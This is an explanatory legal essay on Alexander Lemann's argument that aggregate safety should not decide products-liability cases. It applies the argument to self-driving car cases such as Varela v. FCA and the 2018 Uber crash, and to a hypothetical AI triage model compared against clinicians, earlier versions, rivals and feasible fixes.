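# Alexander Lemann's scope problem and liability for AI systems

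## Lemann's argument about self-driving cars

Products liability is the law that determines when the maker of a product must pay for an injury the product caused. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges have built much of it case by case. To judge whether a product was safe enough, a court has to compare it with something, and the choice of comparison can settle the case. Suppose a self-driving car crashes far less often than human drivers do, but one day runs a red light that any sober driver would have stopped for. The car looks safe compared with human drivers as a group, but unsafe compared with the same car with the fault fixed.

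Alexander Lemann, who teaches torts (the law of civil wrongs) at Marquette University Law School, wrote about this problem in a 2019 article. He is also co-author, with David Owen and Mary Davis, of a products liability casebook that reached its ninth edition in 2026. The article is about vehicles. Other AI products raise a similar problem, which is often more acute because a safer version may replace them within months. But the argument would have to be extended to cover them, and whether that succeeds depends largely on how well the argument works for cars.

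### Liability rules and tests for defects

People who sue carmakers usually plead both negligence and strict liability. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. For example, a carmaker that skips brake tests to meet a launch date is negligent if the brakes then fail. The best-known formula for negligence comes from a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If a part costs $100 per car and a fatal crash counts as a $10 million loss, leaving the part out is negligent if the part would have cut the chance of such a crash over the car's life by more than 1 in 100,000.

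Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. If a car leaves the factory with a cracked axle, the maker pays for the resulting crash even if it inspected the car carefully. In product law, the injured person usually still has to prove that the product was defective. The cracked axle is a manufacturing defect because the car wasn't built as designed. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every car built to that design has it. A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, expect design defects to matter most when self-driving cars crash.

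Courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a change would have prevented more harm than it cost. A fuel tank mounted outside the frame fails this test if moving it inside would have been cheap and prevented many fires. The version of the test in the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer design that the maker should have sold. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A car that speeds up when the driver presses the brake fails this test, even if the injured person doesn't propose an alternative design.

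The risk-utility test is close to Hand's formula for negligence, even though many courts apply it under the name of strict liability. Twerski and Henderson (2009) say so in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*. They drafted the 1998 text and were defending their own work when they reported that, in the great majority of states, a design claim reaches a jury only with plausible proof of a reasonable alternative design. A minority of states still use the consumer expectations test, but most of the argument about self-driving cars uses the risk-utility test.

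### The 2019 argument

In *Autonomous Vehicles, Technological Progress, and the Scope Problem in Products Liability*, Lemann (2019) writes that most tort scholars start from a policy goal. They expect self-driving cars to save tens of thousands of lives a year, and they look for the liability rule that will speed adoption while still giving makers a reason to improve the cars. The resulting proposals range from immunity for makers to absolute liability, and many would replace ordinary products liability with a special system for self-driving cars.

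Lemann argues that how safe self-driving cars are relative to other cars should not affect whether or how their makers are liable for a crash. In support, Lemann cites the history of lawsuits over vehicle design and finds that courts have hesitated to make such comparisons. They have generally declined to hold makers of older, more dangerous cars liable simply because those cars lack the latest safety features, or to excuse makers of newer cars simply because those cars are safer overall.

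Lemann concedes that these refusals can be inefficient, because they do not always minimize the number or cost of accidents. On Lemann's reading, products liability in such cases provides redress by letting a person whom a defective product has wronged make the wrongdoer answer for it. Lemann then applies the idea to the four deaths that self-driving vehicles had caused by 2019. An ordinary car should not count as defective just because it relies on a human driver, and the maker of a self-driving car should not be immune when a defect in it injures someone.

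The article's abstract does not define the "scope problem" of its title, but the term can reasonably be read as the question of how broad a comparison to make when judging whether a product was safe enough. A broad comparison covers aggregate safety, meaning a product's total rate of harm across all its uses, while a narrow one covers only the feature that failed and what the maker could have done about it.

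Cases gathered by other scholars support the claim about newer cars fairly well. In *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, Marchant and Lindor (2012) describe a series of suits in the 1990s over General Motors pickups with fuel tanks on the side, outside the frame. The plaintiffs said this raised the risk of fatal fires after side impacts. General Motors answered that the trucks' death rates across all types of crashes were no higher than those of other vehicles. Juries still awarded large punitive damages. In a Texas case, an appeals court upheld a $950,000 award to a woman whose airbag had deployed late, although airbags save lives overall.

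Rulings on evidence are better evidence of what the law is than jury verdicts, since jurors give no reasons. Marchant and Lindor report several such rulings in cases about all-terrain vehicles. Judges have generally kept manufacturers from telling juries how these vehicles compare with snowmobiles or motorcycles, because they considered such figures irrelevant and prejudicial. In 1995 the Wisconsin Supreme Court overturned a verdict for Honda because the trial judge had admitted comparative risk evidence. But when plaintiffs had brought up accident statistics themselves, judges let the manufacturer respond with statistics too, and let it use them to argue against punitive damages. Prescription drugs are another exception: under the 1998 *Restatement*, a drug has no design defect if its benefits outweigh its risks for some group of patients. Marchant and Bazzi treat the controversy over that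 provision as a sign of how firm the general rule is. Lemann's word "generally" is about right, since the rule is firm but has exceptions.

### Varela v. FCA and the missing brake

The claim about older cars is harder to state precisely, as an Arizona case shows. In 2015 a Jeep Grand Cherokee travelling at over 60 miles per hour hit Melissa Varela's car from behind after she had stopped in traffic. The crash injured Varela and killed her four-year-old daughter. The Jeep, a 2014 model, had no automatic emergency braking, a system that senses a coming collision and brakes if the driver does not. Its maker, FCA (Fiat Chrysler), fitted the system as standard on the two most expensive of the model's five trim levels, sold it as an option on two others and left it off the cheapest. The Jeep that hit Varela was a middle trim, and the driver had not bought the option. Insurance Journal (2022) reported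 that the feature costs carmakers about $100, and quoted Varela's lawyer complaining that they bundle it with moonroofs and leather seats.

Varela sued for negligence and defective design, among other things. She argued that FCA had a working braking system and should have put it on every Grand Cherokee, not that a rival had invented a better one.

The trial court dismissed the case on a different ground, preemption, the doctrine that federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had rejected a petition to require automatic braking. The trial court took this as a federal decision to leave the choice to carmakers. Three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed in *Varela v. FCA US* (2020). They pointed out that NHTSA had rejected the petition mainly because carmakers were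 already adopting the system quickly. Companies with more than 99 percent of American light-vehicle sales had promised to fit it to nearly all their cars by 2022. FCA also argued that such lawsuits would punish a company for introducing a new feature gradually, which lets it find unintended consequences before the feature is on every car. The judges thought competition would keep carmakers innovating anyway.

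Lemann wrote about the ruling six weeks later in *As We Approach our Autonomous Future* (2020), a post on Marquette University Law School's faculty blog. Scholars had worried a great deal about liability for makers of self-driving cars, but had paid much less attention to whether makers of ordinary cars would face new liability as automated features spread. Based on the Arizona opinion, Lemann's answer to whether courts and juries would come to see conventional cars as defective was "maybe so". The post reduces the dispute to whether a court should compare a car with the safest cars on the road or with the typical car that came before it, and Lemann leaves that question open.

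In March 2022 the Arizona Supreme Court also found no preemption in *Varela v. FCA US LLC*. The court replaced the lower court's reasoning with its own and overruled *Dashi v. Nissan*, a 2019 decision that had gone the other way on very similar facts. It remarked that a verdict for Varela might push carmakers to make the brake standard on all trims, which was what the regulator wanted. It did not decide whether the Jeep was defective, and it sent the case back to the trial court. FCA said it would raise its other defenses there.

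So *Varela* does not refute Lemann. Neither appellate court held that a car is defective because it lacks a safety feature; they held only that federal law did not stop Varela from trying to prove it. The case does show how much Lemann's account depends on the word "simply". FCA was selling the same model with the brake in the same year, so the Jeep was not an old car that lacked newer technology. A cheap part, already designed and on sale, is about as strong a reasonable alternative design as a plaintiff could offer, and a court could find the Jeep defective for lacking it under the ordinary risk-utility test.

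Lemann's conclusion about human drivers is better supported. Calling a car defective because a person has to drive it amounts to saying that the buyer should have had a different kind of product. Lawyers call this categorical or category liability, and Twerski and Henderson say that American courts have never imposed it. But cars are becoming automated one option at a time. Lemann makes the same point in the blog post, writing that most of the progress is coming as small improvements to features already on the road. If makers are required to include each cheap feature, those who sell ordinary cars could lose much of their protection from liability, even if no court ever declares the whole category defective.

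### The argument that liability delays safer cars

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has argued with two sets of co-authors that ordinary liability rules could keep life-saving self-driving cars off the road. In a federal study of 5,471 crashes, which Marchant and Lindor cite, NHTSA identified the driver as the primary cause in 5,096 and the vehicle in 130. Drivers and their insurers therefore now bear most of the cost of crashes, but if a car has no driver, the claims move to the manufacturer.

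In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 100 crashes, and the carmaker pays for 3 of them. Self-driving cars on the same roads have 20 crashes, and the carmaker pays for 15. The carmaker now pays for five times as many crashes, even though the total has fallen by 80%.

Marchant and Lindor expect manufacturers to lose most of these cases because a jury would compare the self-driving car with a slightly different version of itself, one with the adjustment that would have prevented the crash, rather than with a human driver. With hindsight, an expert witness can nearly always describe such an adjustment, and its cost will look tiny beside a death. Marchant and Lindor add that jurors tend to distrust exotic technology and that people get especially angry when a safety device hurts them. Carmakers could raise prices to cover the cost of liability, but buyers undervalue protection against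 future risks, so fewer people would buy the safer car than would be good for everyone.

Vaccines are the best precedent for this fear. They do enormous good, but manufacturers were still liable for the rare injuries. Marchant and Bazzi say that liability was driving vaccines off the market before Congress stepped in with a 1986 statute. Congress gave makers of small aircraft some protection in 1994 for similar reasons.

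For cars, though, the fear that liability will keep safer vehicles off the road is a prediction based on legal doctrine, past verdicts and research on jurors, not on any measured delay. Some of the evidence Marchant and Bazzi report goes against it. Waymo, Google's sister company, began charging for rides near Phoenix in 2018 under ordinary liability law, and Volvo had promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, thinks the calls to upend conventional liability are ahistorical and that accident victims do not need them. Since then plaintiffs have begun to win, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to a Florida jury in 2025. A large verdict shows that the legal risk is real, but Marchant's argument also depends on how many safer cars that risk has kept off the road, which a verdict does not measure.

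### From what courts have done to what they should do

Like Lemann, Marchant and Bazzi say that better overall safety is no defense when a particular design fails, and they cite similar history. But they see that history as a problem and end by calling for some kind of public policy intervention, while Lemann sees it as a reason to leave the rule alone. Past court decisions don't by themselves justify the rule, so Lemann needs a further premise about what tort law is for.

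The idea of redress supplies one. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, works within the same tradition, which treats tort law as corrective justice, meaning that someone who wrongs another person owes that person repair. This duty does not shrink because the wrongdoer has helped other people. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients still owes damages to the one whose artery she carelessly cut. If this is the right way to think about a car crash, aggregate safety is irrelevant, because the people a self-driving car saves are not the plaintiff. Some existing law also leans this way. In *Varela*, the Arizona Supreme Court noted that the state's constitution protects the right to seek redress for injury, and gave this as one reason for caution before letting federal policy displace a lawsuit.

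An economist could also explain much of the case history, which weakens its support for this premise. Twerski and Henderson distinguish a marginal comparison, in which a court looks for a safer, cost-effective version of the same kind of product, from an aggregate one, in which it weighs the whole category's benefits against its risks. A court that makes only marginal comparisons will ignore a car's overall record, and it may do so for the sake of efficiency, since pressing manufacturers to adopt each worthwhile improvement also prevents accidents. Marchant and Bazzi accept that there is an economic case for making the manufacturer of a beneficial product pay, because the product's price then spreads the cost of injuries over all its users. The refusals Lemann describes are clearly inefficient only where liability keeps the safer product from being sold at all. The legal scholar Bradley Wendel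 (2018) is closer to Lemann. Wendel thinks the economic account of negligence misdescribes modern products liability, because a jury can judge what is "reasonable" by ordinary community ethics.

Delaying self-driving cars could also lead to deaths for which no one would have a legal claim. The National Safety Council estimated that about 40,100 people died in American motor vehicle accidents in 2017. If self-driving cars would prevent even a tenth of such deaths, each year of delay would mean about 4,000 more deaths. A defender of redress can reply that a judge in a single lawsuit is badly placed to weigh those lives, and that a legislature can do so, as Congress did with vaccines. If that is right, as it seems to be, Lemann's argument is strong advice to courts applying existing law but much weaker advice to a legislature deciding whether to change it.

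Even courts need more than the idea of redress to decide these cases. Lemann would give redress to people whom a *defective* product has wronged, so a court must know what makes a car defective before it can say who is entitled to anything. Under the risk-utility test, the court compares the car with a safer version that the maker could have sold. Lemann's argument excludes the car's total record from this decision, but the court still has to choose which safer version to use in the comparison.

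## Choosing what to compare an AI system with

A baseline is what a court compares a product with to judge its safety. For an AI system, the court could use a human doing the same task, the system's previous version, the best competing system on sale when it was released, a later version, or the same system with one feasible change. An invented example shows how much depends on the choice.

Suppose a company sells hospitals a triage model that reads patients' messages and flags the urgent ones. For every 10,000 patients, clinicians working without the model miss 40 urgent cases. Version 1 of the model misses 20, and the best rival on sale at the time misses 12. Six months later the company releases version 2, which misses 8. Six of version 1's 20 misses involve patients who didn't write in English. The company could have sent all such messages straight to a nurse, who would have caught those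 6 cases, so version 1 would have missed only 14.

| Baseline | Urgent cases missed per 10,000 | Version 1 (20 misses) by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 40 | 20 fewer misses |
| Previous version | None existed | No comparison possible |
| Best rival at release | 12 | 8 more misses |
| Version 2, six months later | 8 | 12 more misses |
| Version 1 with non-English messages sent to a nurse | 14 | 6 more misses |

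A lawsuit is usually about one patient, and these totals don't show which patients each system misses. If Version 1's 20 misses are all among the 40 patients clinicians miss, the model misses nobody a clinician would have caught. If they are 20 entirely different patients, the model catches all 40 that clinicians miss but misses 20 that a clinician would have caught.

### A human doing the task

Comparing the model with clinicians makes sense for a hospital deciding whether to buy it, because the hospital relies on clinicians now. Jurors also have some idea of what to expect from a competent person.

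But the human average is hard to define. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen give the example of a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather. The human average includes driving in snow and driving drunk, and the average car is 12 years old, so the comparison favors the new car. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. The 40 misses in the triage example would likewise depend on whether the clinicians were specialists or exhausted junior doctors.

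Even a sound average would not settle who is at fault for a particular injury. Like Lemann, Koopman and Widen think a good overall record does not excuse negligence. In their view, halving the death rate should not excuse a computer driver that negligently runs a red light, unless lawmakers choose to displace ordinary liability. But they still use a human baseline, asking what a careful driver would have done at that light rather than using the average driver's record. Version 1 halves the number of missed cases, but it could still fail this narrower comparison if any competent clinician would have recognized the patient's symptoms.

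People may also expect different things from humans and machines. In Puro's (2026) profile *When AI takes the wheel, who's responsible?*, Gregory Keating, a tort scholar at the University of Southern California, calls these expectations contradictory. When considering whether to allow driverless cars on the road, people want the cars to be much safer than those with drivers, but after a crash they seem to demand more of the humans involved. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber, as far as Keating can tell, faced little legal exposure.

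Keating also thinks that human and software mistakes differ. A person who fails to see a pedestrian is usually able to see pedestrians but has had a lapse. The Uber car lacked that ability, and software with such a flaw will fail again whenever the same conditions recur. A repeated software failure therefore looks more like a design defect than a human slip. For example, at every hospital that used it, version 1 would keep missing patients like the six who didn't write in English.

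### Earlier versions, rivals and later versions

The previous version is a convenient baseline. The company knows how it performed, and comparing the two versions shows what an update has broken. But the standard then depends on how well the company's earlier model did. A company whose first model missed 60 cases could release one that missed 50, which is worse than the clinicians, and still pass.

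This baseline matters more for version 2. Version 2 catches 15 of the 20 patients whom version 1 missed, but it misses 3 whom version 1 would have caught, for a total of 8 missed. It has the best record of any product in the example, yet those 3 patients would have been safer before the update. If the hospitals using it see a million patients a year, 300 of them will be in that position.

If only aggregate safety counts, the company owes the three patients nothing, because going back to version 1 would catch these three but miss 15 others. Lemann's view is more favorable to the three, but it still requires a defect, and version 2 isn't necessarily defective just because version 1 would have caught them. A court applying the risk-utility test would be unlikely to accept version 1 as a reasonable alternative design, since it misses 12 more people than version 2.

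The three patients could make a better proposal, which is to run both versions and flag a patient if either one does. This would miss only the five patients whom both versions miss, but it would produce more false alarms. If the arrangement was feasible and its benefits justified the extra false alarms, they have a strong claim despite version 2's better record. If not, the company should at least have checked before release whether version 2 still caught the cases that version 1 caught, and told hospitals about any new weakness it found.

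Koopman and Widen call a change a "risk transfer" if it reduces total harm but increases harm to an identifiable group. They expect the public to reject such changes, especially when the group is vulnerable. The term would fit here if the three patients had something in common, such as pregnancy. If they have nothing in common that the company could have discovered, it is hard to see what warning would have helped them.

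The rival that misses 12 is good evidence of what was feasible, because someone was already selling it. But if every product had to match the best one, every company except the leader would be constantly exposed to liability. The rival might also miss fewer cases only because it flags far more patients. Lemann's reasoning about older cars would also protect a model that was merely second best. The rival is more useful as evidence about a particular feature. If it already sent non-English messages to a nurse, the company could hardly claim that doing so was impractical.

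Version 2 is the weakest baseline for judging version 1, because a company that had a solution in July could not necessarily have found it in January. Also, if every improvement made the previous product defective, a company could reduce its liability by improving its products more slowly.

### The same system with one feasible change

This is the usual baseline under the risk-utility test. It is tied to the failure that injured the plaintiff, and it gives the company something definite to do. In the triage example, it would help the six patients whose messages should have gone to a nurse, but not the other 14.

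A narrower comparison can also reverse the result of a broader one. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis of early adopters of an automated driving feature. After adjustment, these drivers' estimated crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than with it off. Even with the feature on, their cars reportedly did much better than the American fleet, which on average lacked comparable safety equipment. The feature therefore looks safe when compared with the fleet, because the gains from other equipment hide the harm from the new feature. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy".

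This baseline suffers from the hindsight problem that Marchant and Lindor describe. It also assumes that an engineer can change one part of a product without affecting the rest, which is roughly true of many car parts but much less true of an AI model.

### Fast improvement and the release date

Courts usually judge a design by the state of the art, meaning the safety that was technically achievable when the product was sold. For a car, the model year is a precise enough date, but an AI system may change several times in a year, and the cost of making it safer may change just as quickly.

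The research group Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, had fallen about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

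This matters because the risk-utility test weighs the cost of a precaution. Suppose the triage company could have used a second AI model to check the first, but decided in January that this was too expensive. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the check would cost a little over a quarter as much by July. Omitting it could be reasonable at release but become unreasonable before the next version came out.

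But the size of the decline depends on the measure. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year (0.73 log points). The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models used more tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. Two honest experts could therefore give a jury very different accounts of whether a safeguard was getting cheaper.

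AI development also seems to be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the work. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

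These figures measure performance on tests, not how often users are injured, and a model can improve at mathematics without getting better at recognizing heart attacks. High scores don't guarantee good work either. *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial in which Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities. A plaintiff therefore can't prove that an old model was defective by pointing to a new model's scores. But because models improve quickly, evidence about what is feasible soon goes out of date.

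Updates make it harder to say which date counts. Suppose a hospital is still using version 1 in August, a month after version 2 came out, and version 1 misses a patient whom version 2 would have caught. Version 2 did not exist in January, when the hospital signed the contract. But if the company runs the model on its own servers, it was still supplying version 1 in August, when it had a safer model ready. August seems the fairer date if the company controlled the update, since it could have updated the model then. If the hospital refused the update, the case against the company is much weaker.

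A later fix can also make an earlier design look worse than it was. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits this by barring plaintiffs in federal court from using a repair made after the injury to prove that the product was defective, though they can use it to show that the repair was feasible if the company disputes that. The rule doesn't cover changes made before the injury, so in the August case the jury could hear about the July update, even though the company designed version 1 months earlier. This will happen more often when companies update their products frequently, so judges will need to remind juries that a fix from July is weak evidence of what the company could have done in January.

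### What investigators found in the Uber crash

Lemann's rule works only if a court can identify a defect without relying on the product's overall record. The Uber crash is the best evidence that courts can do this for self-driving cars.

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argue in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* that standards based on negligent driving and defective products will become "outmoded or inconsequential" once highly automated vehicles are common. Other scholars feared that judges and jurors could never understand the algorithms. Lemann replied in January 2020 with *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All*, another post on the Marquette faculty blog. It discusses the final crash report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

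The car's sensors detected Herzberg about five and a half seconds before the crash, which was plenty of time to slow down, but the car still hit her at 39 miles per hour. The software predicted where an object would go partly from its past positions and partly from what objects of that type usually do. It assigned pedestrians in a crosswalk the goal of crossing the street but assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere on the road, and Herzberg was jaywalking. The software also kept changing its classification of her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle, and each time it discarded its record of her past positions.

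Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking so that they wouldn't interfere with its tests. Investigators found that these systems would have prevented the crash. Uber later corrected both programming errors.

Lemann calls the programming decisions "obviously negligent" in retrospect, and a court could judge each of them without knowing how many miles Uber's cars had driven safely. Each decision also suggests a feasible change. But the errors investigators identified were in rules that engineers had written or could have written. Lemann limits his conclusion to "this particular incident" and leaves open whether later malfunctions might be too esoteric for people to understand.

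### Errors that come from training

Many AI systems, including language models, get most of their behavior from weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the system's outputs fit the training examples. If the triage model misses a heart attack because the patient described it as indigestion, there may be no rule about indigestion for an engineer to find.

That alone need not defeat a lawsuit. Casey points out that faulty software has killed people before, and that establishing fault did not require finding the faulty line of code. A plaintiff could show that version 1 repeatedly misses heart attacks when patients mention indigestion. Calling that pattern a defect would be reasonable, because people can describe it and test for it without knowing the model's total error rate. An isolated miss is harder to classify, because treating every miss as a defect would make the company insure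 every patient against error, while treating none as a defect would give it the immunity that Lemann rejects.

A defect in a learned model is also harder to fix in isolation. Moving a truck's fuel tank doesn't make its headlights fail, but retraining a model to recognize more heart attacks may cause it to miss some strokes. The plaintiff's "one change" may amount to a different model with different errors, like version 2. To decide whether that model is a reasonable alternative, a court has to weigh the diagnoses it would catch against the ones it would newly miss, which means considering aggregate safety after all. Cars raise the same difficulty to a lesser degree, since an airbag can injure one passenger while saving many others. For learned models, though, it is the most serious obstacle to extending Lemann's argument. Keating, too, told Puro that design-defect lawsuits over rapidly evolving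 AI would be "very complicated".

General-purpose models are also hard to compare with people because they often have no human counterpart. The same chatbot may explain a drug dose, review a lease and keep a lonely person company. Its answer about the drug might be worse than a pharmacist's but better than the web page the user would otherwise have read. A total rate of harm across such different uses isn't meaningful either, which makes it easier to agree with Lemann that the total shouldn't decide the case. The company's marketing can sometimes provide a human baseline. If it advertises the chatbot as a source of medical advice, a court could fairly ask what a competent clinician would have told the user.

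### Judging the choices around the model

The best reply on Lemann's behalf, which extends his own argument, is that a company makes many decisions that don't depend on understanding the weights. It decides which cases to test before release, which uses to permit, how to monitor the model afterwards and what to warn customers about. A court can judge these decisions one by one. For the triage model, it could ask whether the company tested messages in other languages, whether it let hospitals rely on the model without a nurse's review, and whether it investigated the misses that hospitals reported.

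The Uber crash supports the extension. The car's shifting classification of Herzberg is the part of the failure most like an error from training. Even if nobody could explain why the car classified her as a vehicle, investigators could still find fault with two choices. The software discarded her tracking history each time the classification changed, and Uber had turned off a braking system that would have stopped the car.

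Courts would still need some statistics to judge such choices. For example, they would need to know how often the model failed on non-English messages to decide whether the company had tested it properly on them. That rate covers only one kind of patient and one kind of failure, so using it is consistent with Lemann's refusal to let the product's total record decide the case.

Causation is a bigger difficulty. Sending non-English messages to a nurse would have caught all six of those patients, so each could show that the company's choice made the difference. A patient whose case fits no pattern might be able to prove that the company's testing was careless, but not that better testing would have produced a model that flagged her message. Even if the company tested, monitored and warned with great care, the model would still miss someone. Judging the company's choices one by one would then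 find no defect, and that patient would recover nothing under a rule that requires one.

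## Choosing between negligence, strict liability and design defect

Liability that required neither carelessness nor a defect could compensate patients even when no reasonable precaution would have helped them. It would also affect which products companies sell and how safe they make them. Adding money to the triage example shows how.

Suppose hospitals use version 1 for 50,000 patients a year. It misses 100 urgent cases, and each miss does $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The company could spend $200,000 a year on a check that prevents 2 misses per 10,000 patients, which is 10 misses and $1 million of harm a year. The table shows what the company would pay each year for damages and the check, assuming that everyone with a valid claim sues and that lawsuits cost nothing.

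| Rule | What a court compares version 1 with | Bill without the check | Bill with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence or design defect, if patients can prove the check would have caught their cases | Version 1 with the check | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Negligence or design defect, if patients can't prove this | Version 1 with the check | $0 | $200,000 |
| Liability for every miss | Nothing | $10 million | $9.2 million |
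| No liability if the model is at least twice as safe as clinicians | Clinicians | $0 | $200,000 |

### Negligence and design defect

Omitting the check fails the risk-utility test, because the check would have prevented $1 million of harm for $200,000. It doesn't matter that the model misses half as many cases as clinicians do. Omitting the check is also negligent under Hand's formula. Under either rule, a patient usually has to prove that the check was feasible and worth its cost, and that it would have caught her case. If the 10 patients can prove this, the company saves $800,000 a year by adding the check. The other 90 then bear $9 million of harm themselves, unless they can point to another worthwhile change.

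The jury examines the finished product in a design-defect claim and the company's conduct in a negligence claim. The difference is small for a truck's fuel tank, but Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it matters much more for general-purpose AI models, and defends negligence as the main rule for them. Developers find a model's weights through an automated search rather than designing them. They do write the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, so if a prompt tells the model to please its users, a plaintiff can sensibly call that a bad design. But if the complaint is that the company tested too little and released a model with a hidden flaw, asking jurors about "an alternative design" is likely to confuse them. And if human reviewers failed to notice that someone was misusing the model, the model's design may have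 had nothing to do with the harm.

Ramakrishnan quotes a similar objection from the legal scholar Bryan Choi, who worries that courts applying products liability will focus on the AI system as an object and neglect the human work behind it. Catherine Sharkey, a leading defender of products liability for AI, replies that plaintiffs can cite that work, including how developers cleaned their data and tested their models, to support a products claim. Either approach would work for the triage check, but negligence is a better fit for careless testing in other languages. Plaintiffs can often plead both, but a weak design claim may hurt the negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find no defect in a vehicle's design and still find that the company had designed it negligently.

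Current lawsuits give some idea of what a reasonable alternative design for a language model might be. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, plaintiffs suing over chatbots complain of "sycophancy", a tendency to affirm whatever the user says, and propose safer designs such as hard refusals for self-harm content. People can understand that proposal without interpreting the model's weights. But its drawbacks are hard to estimate, because a model that always refuses will also turn away people with good reasons to ask, such as Ramakrishnan's example of a lawyer researching AI liability for suicides. To compare the two designs properly, an expert would have to test both on many kinds of conversation.

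Which side must do that work depends on the state. In some states, the injured person must prove that there was a reasonable alternative design, which requires an expert and access to the model. Under California's standard jury instruction, once she shows that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This seems better for opaque models, since the company already has the model and its test results.

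### Proving that the check would have helped

A plaintiff with a good alternative design can still lose on causation. The check would have caught 10 of the 100 missed cases. If nobody can tell which 10, each patient has a 10% chance of being one of them. Civil courts usually require a patient to prove that the check would more likely than not have caught their case, so all 100 lose. Everyone agrees the company should have added the check, but it saves $200,000 a year by leaving it out.

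Software sometimes makes it possible to test this. If the company kept the patient's message, an expert can run it through the model with the check switched on. Casey relies heavily on such records. His main example is a 2017 collision in San Francisco, in which a self-driving car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began changing lanes, turned back and hit a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. The police blamed Nilsson, who sued, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey argues that with detailed logs, courts can apply *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old doctrine under which a jury may infer negligence from the circumstances of an accident.

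This works only if there are logs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record how people use it, but once it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it may be impossible to show that a criminal used that model and not another. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation can therefore reward the riskier kind of release. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish liability when harm occurs. If the missing precaution was more testing, there is also no improved model on which to replay the message.

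Courts can relax the standard of proof. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan cites this and other cases to show that judges often help plaintiffs who have strong evidence of negligence. But in the triage case, this could let all 100 patients collect full damages, and the company would owe $10 million for an omission that did $1 million of harm. Paying each patient 10% of her loss, or $10,000, would be more accurate. The total would be $1 million, and the company would again have a good reason to add the check. Some courts already award damages this way to patients whose doctors negligently reduced their chance of recovery.

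Ramakrishnan also proposes a shortcut for proving negligence. If a model fails in a clearly unacceptable way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff could go to the jury without further evidence of the company's negligence. A stronger version would require the company to prove that it was careful. Ramakrishnan would not extend the shortcut to a plausible but wrong diagnosis, so it might help a patient who reported "crushing chest pain" but probably not one who complained of indigestion.

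### Liability for every miss

Strict liability without a defect requirement seems to avoid the choice of baseline. If the patient shows that the model missed her case and that the miss harmed her, the company pays. All 100 patients receive compensation instead of 10. The company still saves $800,000 by adding the check, which lowers its bill from $10 million to $9.2 million. It also has a reason to look for improvements that no plaintiff's expert would have thought of.

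The drawback appears when the hospital compares the model with its own staff. At 40 misses per 10,000 patients, clinicians would miss 200 cases, doing $20 million of harm. But doctors and nurses are generally liable only for negligence, so if one miss in ten is negligent, they or their employers pay $2 million. A company that pays $9.2 million has to recover it from its customers, so the model would have to save the hospital at least another $7.2 million a year, or $144 per patient, to be worth buying. Otherwise the hospital would save money by keeping the clinicians, even though they do $11 million more harm than the model with the check.

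This is the best argument against strict liability for AI, but it depends on treating clinicians more leniently than AI. If hospitals also had to pay for every clinician's miss, they would owe $20 million and would have a strong financial reason to buy the model. The example shows a problem with applying strict liability to only one of two ways of doing the same job.

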